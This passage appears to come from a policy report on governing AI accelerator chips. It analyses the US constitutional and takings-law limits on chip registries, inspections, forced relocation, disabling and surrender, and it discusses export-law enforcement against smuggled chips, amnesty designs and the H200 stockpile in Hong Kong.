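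Part of the act lapsed in August after a federal judge in Texas ruled against the government (Diaz, 2026, *Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision*). President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to appeal, according to CBS News' sources (*Trump ordered DOJ not to appeal ruling that loosened limits*). In October the department said it would stop broadly enforcing registration for silencers and several kinds of gun (Williams, 2026, *Justice Department eases federal registration requirements for silencers, short-barreled rifles*). A chip registry could also fail after a single trial judge's ruling if the administration didn't want to defend it.

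Registry data can also include trade secrets, which the Supreme Court treats as property. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned test data that the pesticide maker Monsanto gave the Environmental Protection Agency to get its products approved. The agency could use the data to assess competitors' products and disclose some of it to the public. The Court held that Monsanto's rights depended on what the law guaranteed when the company submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality, so breaching it could be a taking. After 1978 the law set out how the agency could use companies' data, and a company that submitted data anyway had no claim.

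A chip registry couldn't safely rely on a similar warning, because someone who registers a chip bought in 2023 gets nothing in return, whereas Monsanto gave up its data in exchange for permission to sell pesticides. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that could have made cigarette ingredient lists public. Keeping the registry confidential would avoid most of this risk.

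### Can owners refuse because the answer would incriminate them?

The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case. Federal law required Miles Haynes to register his sawed-off shotgun, but the duty applied mainly to people who had obtained such guns illegally, so registering would have amounted to a confession. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the government could not punish him for refusing to register.

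Congress then rewrote the law so that prosecutors couldn't use registration information as evidence of earlier offenses. The Court upheld the new version in 1971.

*Haynes* would probably help few chip owners, because a duty that covers everybody with an accelerator doesn't single out criminals. In *California v. Byers* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made drivers stop and give their names after an accident, even though this would help convict some of them. A person with smuggled chips would have a stronger case for refusing to register if the form asked where the chips came from. Lawmakers could solve this as Congress did for guns, by barring prosecutors from using the answers against the person who gave them.

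Companies have no such privilege. The Supreme Court has long held that it belongs only to individuals, partly because regulators couldn't police organizations that were free to withhold incriminating records. The rule applies even to tiny companies. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), a man who ran two small corporations had to hand over their records even though they might incriminate him personally. His only protection was that prosecutors couldn't tell the jury he had produced them. A person who trades without forming a company can still sometimes refuse to hand over records, but most AI computing power belongs to corporations.

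### Inspection

The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest records to any police officer who asked, and a hotel keeper who refused could go to jail for up to six months. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down this rule 5–4 because hotel keepers had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review an officer's demand before they faced punishment for refusing it.

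Businesses in a "closely regulated" industry get less protection from warrantless searches. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court let police search a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant, under a law meant to catch car thieves. A law allowing such searches must serve a substantial government interest, the searches must be necessary to make it work, and it must limit when and what officials can search.

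Data centers probably don't qualify as a closely regulated industry. In *Patel*, the Court said it had recognized only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels, although cities had licensed and regulated them for generations. A new chip law could label data centers closely regulated, but a court might not accept that.

Inspectors could instead get administrative warrants, which don't require evidence of a crime. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a case about workplace safety inspections, the Court said a warrant could rest on a neutral plan for choosing which businesses to visit. Randomly selecting a tenth of registered sites each year should meet that standard. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the owner, so inspectors could still arrive unannounced. The government could also make consent to inspections a condition of contracts or export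 licenses, but that wouldn't apply to owners who want neither.

### When does a rule count as a taking?

The Fifth Amendment also requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. In a physical taking, the government seizes or occupies the property, or lets somebody else do so. In a regulatory taking, the owner keeps the property, but the government restricts its use so severely that the effect is similar.

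Even a very small physical taking requires payment. A New York State law made Jean Loretto let a cable television company attach wires and boxes to her apartment building. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court called this a taking even though the equipment occupied hardly any space. The Court suggested that a law requiring landlords to install and own such equipment would be different.

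Some researchers want to add guard processors and cameras to existing clusters. Whether the government must compensate the company may depend on who owns the devices. If the government owned a device inside a company's server, the company could cite *Loretto* to argue that it was owed compensation. A law that made the company buy and own the device would look more like a rule requiring smoke detectors.

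Government inspections are also less likely to count as takings than rights of access for outsiders. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organizers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. But it said ordinary health and safety inspections would generally not be takings.

For most other restrictions, courts use a looser test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). The city had refused to allow an office tower on top of Grand Central Terminal, and the Court found no taking. Judges consider how much the rule costs the owner, whether it upsets expectations the owner reasonably relied on when investing, and what kind of action the government took. Owners usually lose under this test.

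### Bans on resale and forced moves

The government could probably ban resale without paying owners, because they could still use their chips. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), traders challenged a federal ban on selling objects made with eagle feathers, including objects made before the birds were protected. The Supreme Court found no taking, because the traders could still keep the objects, give them away or charge people to see them.

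An H100 owner who couldn't sell would be better off than those traders, since the chip could still earn rent. A broker with a warehouse of servers would be worse off, because selling is the broker's whole business. Lenders who had accepted chips as collateral would also object. *Andrus* suggests that the broker and the lenders would probably both lose, though a court might be more sympathetic to the broker if the law also barred the broker from renting out the chips.

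Whether a forced move would count as a taking is harder to predict. In the earlier example, moving 1,000 H100s cost about 18% of their second-hand value. In *CCA Associates v. United States* (2011), a federal appeals court found that an apartment complex owner's 18% loss was too small to be a taking. For a cheap A100, an order to move could cost the owner the chip's full value, which would make for a much stronger claim. A government could avoid many of these claims by paying for the move.

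The company receiving the chips might have an even stronger claim. If officials forced a data center to give up floor space to other people's servers, the company could argue under *Loretto* and *Cedar Point* that the government had physically taken part of its building. The government would avoid this claim by paying willing hosts instead.

### Disabling chips

Permanently disabling a chip leaves the owner with little more than scrap. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), David Lucas had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots before the state banned building on them. The Supreme Court held that a rule that makes land economically worthless is a taking, unless older principles of property law already prohibited that use.

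But the Court said in the same case that owners of personal property should expect that new rules might make it worthless, at least if its only productive use is to be sold or manufactured for sale. California and other governments rely on this passage to defend bans without compensation. An AI chip's main productive use is computing, so its owner could argue that the passage doesn't apply.

A court might treat a long temporary shutdown more like permanent disabling, because chips would permanently lose much of their value while they were off. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, partly because the land would recover its value once the ban ended. The H100 in the buyback example is worth about $18,600 to its owner, and a shutdown of the same length would eliminate roughly $14,000 of that, or three-quarters.

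### Surrender

If the government takes title to the chips, the best precedent is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A federal program to support raisin prices made growers hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year, for little or no payment. The Supreme Court held that taking raisins requires payment just as taking land does.

The government argued that growers could avoid the program by selling their grapes for uses other than raisins. The Court rejected this argument, and a similar argument that companies could leave the AI business would probably fail too.

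### Must the government pay for goods it orders destroyed?

The closest test is the federal ban on bump stocks, devices that let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost like a machine gun. After a gunman used them to kill 58 people in Las Vegas in 2017, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) classified them as machine guns. It gave owners 90 days to destroy the devices or hand them in, and offered no payment.

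Bump stock owners at first lost in court. In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), the Federal Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that there was no taking because a 1986 law had already banned machine guns when the owners bought their bump stocks, so their ownership had never included a right to keep devices that the law covered. The owners had accepted that ATF's reading of the law was valid.

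In 2024, the Supreme Court decided in *Garland v. Cargill* that bump stocks are not machine guns and struck down ATF's rule. The US Court of Federal Claims, which hears most large claims for money against the federal government, then reopened the compensation claims. In *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (2026), it let the manufacturer Slide Fire seek payment for more than 85,000 destroyed bump stocks. Slide Fire values them at $350 to $1,200 each, or $30 million to $102 million in total.

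The government argued that it hadn't physically taken anything, since Slide Fire had destroyed the bump stocks itself, but the court disagreed. It also let Slide Fire seek the cost of destroying them, because the company's spending had saved the government the same amount. These rulings are preliminary, and the government could still win. In *Lane v. United States*, a federal court in Texas has let a similar takings claim go ahead.

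A chip ban would be harder to defend with the reasoning in *McCutchen*, because no federal law banned possession of H100s when owners bought them. Congress could improve its position for future sales by announcing now that officials may recall any chip sold after a certain date. The Supreme Court has said that buying property after a restriction takes effect doesn't always defeat a claim for compensation, but people who bought chips after that date would find it harder to argue that they had expected to keep them.

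The government may also have to pay compensation for an unlawful order. The court treated ATF's rule as authorized for the purpose of compensation, even though the Supreme Court had struck it down. If the Commerce Department read an old law too broadly and ordered chips destroyed, taxpayers could owe the chips' owners money even after judges canceled the order.

### The magazine cases

Governments have done better in cases about state bans on large-capacity magazines. In *Duncan v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld California's ban on owning magazines that hold more than ten rounds and reaffirmed its 2021 rejection of the owners' takings claim. Owners could sell their magazines to dealers, send them out of state or modify them to hold ten rounds.

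California is asking the Supreme Court not to hear the owners' appeal. Its *Brief in Opposition* (Bonta, Harbourt and colleagues, 2025) argues that if every new ban required payment, governments would have to "regulate by purchase." It notes that a state doesn't compensate everyone who owns a drug it has just outlawed. It also relies on *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), in which the Supreme Court let Virginia order cedar trees cut down, without paying for their value, to stop a disease from spreading to apple orchards.

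The owners' *Petition and Appendix Volume I of III* (2025) replies that California must pay people if it forces them to give up property they lawfully bought and kept. This argument would be stronger against a nationwide chip ban. A Californian can send a magazine to Nevada, but if a federal law banned H100s and export controls restricted sales abroad, many owners would have nowhere to send theirs.

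The Supreme Court has had the appeal since August 2025 but has not decided whether to hear it. The *Second Amendment Case Tracker* (2026) reports that the Court stopped scheduling it for discussion after June 29, 2026, probably to wait for two cases about bans on AR-15-style rifles. The Duke Center for Firearms Law's *SCOTUS Gun Watch 11/30/2026* (2026) listed arguments in those cases for December 2. If the Court then decides the magazine case under the Second Amendment, it may never reach the takings question. Chip owners would learn little from such a ruling, because the right to bear arms does not cover accelerators.

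It is also unclear how much these state cases help the federal government. States have a general power to protect public health and safety, while Congress has only the powers the Constitution lists. The Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, published a commentary pointing out that every Supreme Court case ATF cited to show its ban wasn't a taking involved a state law. Several lower courts have still accepted that the federal government can ban dangerous goods without paying.

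### Acquiring a chip or banning it

How much the government would owe for the same 1,000 H100s could depend on why it took them and what it did with them. If it moved them to a national laboratory and ran its own programs on them, *Horne* would almost certainly require payment. If Congress instead banned all H100s as dangerous and officials destroyed them, the government could cite *Miller* and the magazine cases to argue that it owed nothing, but it is uncertain whether it would win.

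Many realistic plans fall between those two. The MIRI draft treaty would let owners keep working chips in inspected data centers, so a government carrying it out couldn't easily argue that an H100 is dangerous in itself. It would have to show that keeping one where nobody can check it is dangerous. That is a reasonable argument for making owners move their chips, but a weak one for refusing to pay if officials take a small company's chips and let Microsoft keep identical ones.

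Storing surrendered chips for possible future use would also weaken the government's case, because the government would still have something of value. Destroying them would make the ban look more sincere, but the chips are worth billions of dollars. In 1986 Congress avoided a similar problem by letting people keep machine guns they already lawfully owned. According to the Court of Federal Claims, Congress did this partly to avoid paying a large amount of compensation.

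### What one cluster is worth

Suppose a cloud company bought 1,000 H100s for $25,000 each at the start of 2024, and the government takes them at the start of 2027. The company depreciates them evenly over six years. It also has a contract to rent out all of them around the clock for two more years at $2.35 per chip per hour, and pays $0.70 per chip per hour for power and hosting.

| Measure of value | Calculation | Amount |
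|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | 1,000 × $25,000 | $25.0 million |
| Book value | Half the purchase price | $12.5 million |
| Market value | 1,000 × $18,500 (March 2026 price) | $18.5 million |
| Income left on the contract | 1,000 × 17,520 hours × $1.65 | $28.9 million |

A court would probably start with the chips' market value of $18.5 million. Book value is a poor substitute because it depends on the company's accounting choices. With a four-year depreciation period, the same chips would have a book value of only $6.25 million.

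The company usually couldn't also claim compensation for the lost contract. In *Omnia v. United States* (1923), Omnia had the right to buy steel well below the market price, but the government took the steelmaker's entire output during the First World War. The Supreme Court refused to compensate Omnia for its lost profit. An AI developer that rented the chips might also get nothing, unless its agreement gave it a property right in particular machines.

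Market value is fair to the company if it can buy replacements. With $18.5 million, it could buy 1,000 second-hand H100s and keep serving its customer. But if the government took hundreds of thousands of chips at once, replacements would become scarce and their price would rise. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), a case about a tugboat the government took during the Second World War, the Court held that the government didn't have to pay for a price increase caused by its own wartime demand.

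The government may have to pay more when it takes over a running business. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Army had taken over a laundry for several years, and the Supreme Court required the government to pay for the customers the laundry lost during that time. If the government ran a private data center for two years and then gave it back, the owner could make a similar claim.

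Owners might wait years to be paid. Courts rarely block a taking if the owner can sue for payment afterward. The owners in the *Modern Sportsman* case sued in March 2019, and more than seven years later the court was still deciding which of their claims could proceed. An H100 could become almost worthless in that time, though an owner who won would receive interest.

### Which laws would authorize these measures?

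Officials need a law that allows them to compel registration or retirement, even if they are willing to pay. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman took over most US steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't do so without authority from Congress.

Export law gives the government little power to compel registration or retirement of chips already in use, because it mainly covers goods leaving the United States and transfers abroad. The Defense Production Act gives it more power domestically, but contains no clear authority to move or destroy chips for AI safety.

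| Measure | Closest existing power at home | What a new law should add |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Defense Production Act surveys | A permanent duty for all covered owners |
| Inspection | The same act's inspection power | A warrant procedure and rules for routine visits |
| Ban on resale | The same act's power to allocate scarce materials | A power to block sales for safety reasons |
| Forced relocation | None that clearly applies | Approved sites, deadlines and payment for moves |
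| Disabling or destruction | None that clearly applies | Methods, appeals and a rule on compensation |
| Surrender | None that clearly applies in peacetime | A power to take chips and money to pay for them |

The Defense Production Act originally let the president requisition private property, but that power expired in 1953. The act's remaining powers can direct scarce goods to military needs and stop people from hoarding materials that the president designates as scarce. Using them to retire working chips would be hard to justify legally. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court said agencies need clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance.

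A treaty could give Congress more power to act. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a law protecting migratory birds because it carried out a treaty with Britain. But a treaty can't override constitutional rights, so the government would still have to pay for any chips it took.

Scher and colleagues suggest eminent domain, the government's power to buy property from an owner who doesn't want to sell. Courts would probably accept the purpose, because the Supreme Court has allowed aims as broad as local economic development. The main advantage of eminent domain over a buyback is that owners can't refuse. It would not save much money, since buying the 2.5 million H100 equivalents with no named owner at $18,500 each would cost about $46 billion, plus administrative expenses.

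### Property rights in other countries

The European Convention on Human Rights protects the property of companies as well as people. It distinguishes taking property from controlling its use, and both must strike a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's rights. A government that takes property must normally pay an amount reasonably related to its value. But in *James v. United Kingdom* (1986), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that important social or economic reforms can justify paying less than full market value.

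Britain's 1997 handgun ban is a useful precedent for chips. The government paid for surrendered guns and some related equipment, but not for gun businesses' expected future profits. A gun distributor, Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Ltd, challenged this, but the European Court of Human Rights rejected its complaint in 2000, partly because the European Convention on Human Rights doesn't protect expected future income. A European government that paid a reasonable price for banned chips would therefore be in a fairly strong legal position, even if owners also lost rental contracts.

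Foreign companies may also be able to take a government to international arbitration, which investment treaties often allow if it expropriates their property. These treaties usually require payment at market value, and they can cover rules that destroy an investment without formally taking it. The United States has an agreement of this kind with Singapore but not with Malaysia, so an American cloud company could have this protection in Singapore but not across the border in Johor.

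Arbitrators have often upheld genuine safety rules without requiring compensation. In *Methanex v. United States* (2005), a Canadian company lost its claim over California's ban on a gasoline additive. The tribunal said that a nondiscriminatory rule for a public purpose generally isn't expropriation, unless the government had promised the investor not to adopt one. A chip rule would be much harder to defend if it applied only to foreign owners or broke a written promise, such as an agreement letting a company run its data center for ten years. Some treaties also exempt measures that a government considers necessary for its essential security, and this exemption could cover rules on AI chips.

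## What can be done about smuggled chips and owners beyond reach?

Registering a chip can benefit an honest owner, for example by making resale or a warranty claim easier. A dealer in Shenzhen with 200 smuggled H100s would get neither benefit, and would be giving investigators an address and serial numbers that they could trace to the supplier. A fine for failing to register would add little pressure, because smuggling controlled chips already carries up to 20 years in an American prison.

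The holder of a diverted chip isn't always a smuggler, though. A Malaysian cloud company may have bought servers from a broker without knowing the broker had lied to the exporter. A Chinese company may know where its chips came from but have little to fear from American police, and a military laboratory has its own government's protection. Outside pressure works best on the Malaysian company and worst on the laboratory.

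### Export law after the chip has left

American export controls still apply to a chip after it leaves the United States, so a Malaysian owner needs a license to send an H100 on to China. Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, putting the chip inside a foreign-made server doesn't remove the controls, however small the chip's share of the server's value. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of older data center projects with Chinese customers "contestable." So some owners of legacy chips can't be sure whether they have already broken the law, which gives them another reason not to volunteer information.

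The broadest restriction is General Prohibition Ten, in *Part 736* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) export regulations. It bars anyone from buying, selling, financing, storing, transporting, using or servicing a controlled item if they know that somebody violated the export rules in connection with it. It therefore covers the smuggler's landlord, bank, freight company and repairer as well as the smuggler.

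Whether those people break the rules depends on what they know. The regulations count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a data center can't protect itself by deliberately not asking questions. But a company that a broker has fooled is not in breach. Officials could make ignorance harder to claim by publishing the serial numbers of chips they know were diverted, much as police share lists of stolen cars. Hosts would have to read each chip's electronic identity, because labels are easy to change. In December 2025 the Justice Department accused a smuggling network of replacing Nvidia's labels on H100s and H200s with those of a fake company.

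According to BIS's *Part 764*, violators can face fines, forfeiture of seized goods and denial orders, which cut a company off from goods under American export control. A denial order, like other threats to future supply, matters less to a Chinese company that already can't buy the chips legally. It can also use a local host and repairer and a Chinese bank, all of which may do little business in the United States.

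### Withholding repairs and updates

Nvidia can refuse repairs, spare parts and technical help for any chip it traces to a diverted shipment. This hurts owners of the newest machines most, because a liquid-cooled rack with 72 chips is probably much harder to maintain without the manufacturer than a server with eight.

An owner of ordinary H100 servers can replace failed chips with spares. At the Delta supercomputer's replacement rate of 0.82% a year, 1,000 H100s would need about 25 replacements in three years. Buying 3% more chips at the start would cover that, and independent repair shops could fix some of the failures. Delta replaced so few chips that the true rate could be as high as 3% a year, in which case the owner would need about 90 spares. Buying that many would be expensive but probably wouldn't make anyone give up the cluster.

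Software is even harder to withhold. Anyone can download Nvidia's drivers and programming tools, and someone in an unrestricted country can pass them on. An owner who stops updating loses new features and security fixes, but the fixes matter less for a cluster that stays offline.

If Nvidia refused all service, the government would also lose the information in warranty claims. Accepting the inquiry, checking the serial number and reporting a match to BIS would be more useful. Withholding security updates would give up a chance to add tracking and could let criminals take over machines that innocent people use.

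### Informants and undercover buyers

A hidden cluster needs technicians, drivers and accountants, and a reward gives each of them a reason to report it. In April 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed paying people who report chip smuggling 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. A cluster of 1,000 H100s is worth about $18.5 million second-hand, so a fine equal to its value would earn the informant at least $1.85 million.

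The best-known precedent comes from tax enforcement. Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker at the Swiss bank UBS, told American authorities how it helped clients hide money. UBS paid $780 million in 2009 and later handed over the names of thousands of clients. Birkenfeld went to prison for his part in the scheme, then received a $104 million reward from the Internal Revenue Service in 2012. The size of the reward presumably encouraged other bankers to come forward, though the prison sentence may have discouraged some. A chip program could promise leniency to junior participants who report early.

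Rewards don't motivate people who can't safely collect them. A technician in China who gave an American agency details of a state project could face espionage charges, and no payment would compensate for that. A technician in Singapore or Malaysia takes a much smaller risk, so rewards should work better in the countries chips pass through than in the country where most of them end up.

Police can also pose as buyers to find dealers, or as sellers to find customers. American agents once ran a fake export company that sold military parts to an Iranian buyer, Amir Ardebili. They persuaded him to meet them in the country of Georgia, where local police arrested him in 2007. An American court later sentenced him to five years in prison. The operation needed Georgia's cooperation and a buyer willing to travel. Dealers can respond by trading only with people they know. This makes smuggling slower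 and more expensive, but it doesn't recover chips already sold.

### What an amnesty could offer

BIS already has something close to an amnesty. Under the policy in its *Voluntary Self-Disclosure*, a company that finds it may have broken the export rules can report itself and ask permission to keep, use or repair the goods. Someone who did nothing wrong but learns of another person's violation can ask too. If the Malaysian cloud company discovered its broker's lie, it could use this process to make its servers legal. BIS officials will normally recommend approval for anyone who only wants to send the goods back to the United States.

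BIS counts self-disclosure in a company's favor only if it arrives before the government has learned much the same information from someone else and started an inquiry. Even then, the company can be punished, and BIS can refer the case to the Justice Department for prosecution. When deciding whether the holder may keep the goods, officials also consider the licensing policy behind the original violation, so a Chinese company with smuggled Blackwell chips would have little hope of keeping them.

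A true amnesty would give holders a fixed period to declare diverted chips without punishment. They would then either surrender the chips or keep them under inspection. Export law has a small precedent. After the United States lifted its embargo on Libya, BIS set special reporting requirements for people dealing with goods that others might have sent there illegally.

Few owners would surrender working chips without payment. In the buyback example, an H100 was worth about $18,600 to its owner. A 20% chance of losing it and paying a $10,000 fine had an expected cost of about $5,700, so the owner would rather take that risk than give up the chip. But the owner would declare the chip if that meant keeping it, and would pay a fee of up to about $5,700 to do so.

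But the more an amnesty saves its users, the more it rewards smuggling, because future buyers of smuggled chips can do this calculation too. If they think there is an even chance of another free amnesty before anyone catches them, their expected cost falls to about $2,900, and they can pay a smuggler that much more per chip.

Better enforcement after the deadline reduces this problem. If officials doubled the chance of getting caught to 40%, the expected cost of hiding a chip would rise to about $11,400. They could then charge $5,700 for the amnesty, as much as the owner expected to lose when buying the chip, and the owner would still save about $5,700 by declaring it.

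It would also help to limit the amnesty to chips that left the factory before officials announced it. Nobody could then smuggle newly made chips to take advantage of it, and Nvidia's serial numbers would show which chips qualified. Officials could also require holders to name their suppliers, and bar prosecutors from using a declaration against the person who made it.

Whether an amnesty is worth offering depends on the goal. Suppose it brings 30,000 hidden chips under inspection but encourages smugglers to move another 10,000. The number of hidden chips would fall by 20,000, which is a success if the goal is to monitor AI development. It would be a setback if the goal is to keep chips out of China, because 10,000 more chips would have been smuggled and the holders of the other 30,000 would have been allowed to keep them.

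### How earlier amnesties worked

Between 2009 and 2018, the IRS let Americans with secret foreign accounts avoid prosecution by paying back taxes and a penalty. More than 56,000 people took part and paid $11.1 billion. Participation peaked at about 18,000 people in 2011, after UBS agreed to name clients, and fell to 600 in 2017. The timing suggests that people came forward because they thought the government was about to find them.

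Many more people may come forward if they don't have to admit past wrongdoing. Niels Johannesen and colleagues, in *Taxing Hidden Wealth* (2020), estimated that American enforcement led about 50,000 people to disclose offshore accounts worth around $100 billion. Most did so outside the amnesty programs, by reporting the accounts without admitting that they had hidden them before. Similarly, a chip registry that didn't require owners to say where each chip came from might bring in more diverted chips than a formal amnesty, but it would produce fewer leads about smugglers.

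In Indonesia's tax amnesty of 2016 and 2017, people declared assets of about 4,855 trillion rupiah, then worth roughly $365 billion, at tax rates that started at 2%. But they brought only 147 trillion rupiah, or 3% of the total, back from abroad. Chip owners would probably also be much more willing to declare their property than to move it. Indonesia ran another disclosure program in 2022, so people who had expected a second offer were right.

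Gun amnesties have had mixed results. Australians handed in or registered about 57,000 guns during a three-month amnesty in 2017. That is 22% of the 260,000 illegal guns that officials thought were in the country, or less if some of the 57,000 were already legal. This is a good result for a program that paid owners nothing, but such an amnesty appeals most to people who have inherited an old rifle and want to get rid of it.

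In late 1968 the US Congress gave owners of unregistered machine guns and similar weapons 30 days to register and keep them without prosecution, and they registered tens of thousands. Many of the machine guns now sell for more than $10,000, mainly because Congress later froze the supply, so the amnesty gave owners of illegal weapons a windfall. A similar amnesty for chips would give their owners a smaller one, because chips lose value with age.

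### The H200s in Hong Kong

Governments can disagree about whether a chip is legal. In November 2026 Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to allow them into mainland China (carried by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). An H200 counts as one H100e, so the stockpile is about 600,000 H100e, nearly as much as Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled to China by the end of 2025.

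The US government had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a chip in a Hong Kong warehouse counts as already in China. The Chinese government, which wants companies to rely less on American technology, doesn't consider the chip imported until it enters the mainland.

| Where the H200 is | American export rules | Beijing's import rules |
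|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong warehouse, for a licensed buyer | Allowed | Not yet imported |
| Licensed buyer's mainland data center, with Beijing's approval | Allowed | Allowed |
| The same data center, without Beijing's approval | Probably allowed, depending on the license | Illegal import |
| Mainland data center of an unlicensed company | Violation | Illegal import, unless Beijing approved it |

A registry would mislabel some of these chips if it recorded only whether each one was legal or smuggled. Recording only the location would also be unreliable, because pings are too imprecise to show which side of the border a chip is on.

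Sales records might not show the stockpile either. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $25,000 each, that is about 96,000 chips, or a sixth of the number in Hong Kong. The rest may still have belonged to Nvidia or a distributor. In August the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s, built largely for Chinese customers, but it is unclear whether these were the same chips.

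The Financial Times also reported that Beijing wanted companies to use most of their H200s in Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which summarizes the story, points out that Hong Kong can't power them. 600,000 H200s would need 750 megawatts, not counting cooling, if each used as much power as an H100, which draws 1.25 kilowatts including its share of the server.

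Mainland buyers are paying far more than the usual price. By the end of October, one dealer was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. The eight chips alone would have cost about $200,000 at Epoch AI's average price for 2025. With so much profit available a short drive away, some chips were likely to be diverted, and three people told Reuters that small quantities had reached the mainland through intermediaries. Several large internet companies had also received about 10,000 chips each with Beijing's permission.

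On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. The chips in Hong Kong could still go to the mainland, stay where they are or be sold elsewhere. For now, Chinese import officials are doing more than American officials to keep them out of mainland data centers, and Beijing could change that policy at any time.

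### Without the host country's help

A government can make hidden chips in another country more expensive to buy and maintain, but it can't enter the buildings that house them. Even if American officials learned where 5,000 smuggled H100s were in Shenzhen, they couldn't count them, make the owner explain them or confirm that they had been destroyed. An amnesty would help little, because inspectors would still need Beijing's permission to visit the declared chips.

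The MIRI draft treaty tries to solve this by making China a partner. Chinese authorities would have to find hidden clusters in China, and American authorities would have to find those in the United States. Scher and colleagues also expect each country's intelligence agencies to look for clusters that the other has missed or concealed, and to share their suspicions with the treaty's technical body, which could then ask for an inspection.

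Like other investigators, intelligence agencies are much more likely to notice a large secret data center than 16 H100s in an office. They may also be reluctant to share what they know. If the only evidence of a hidden cluster comes from one technician inside it, asking for an inspection could expose that person, so an agency might let the cluster run to keep its source.
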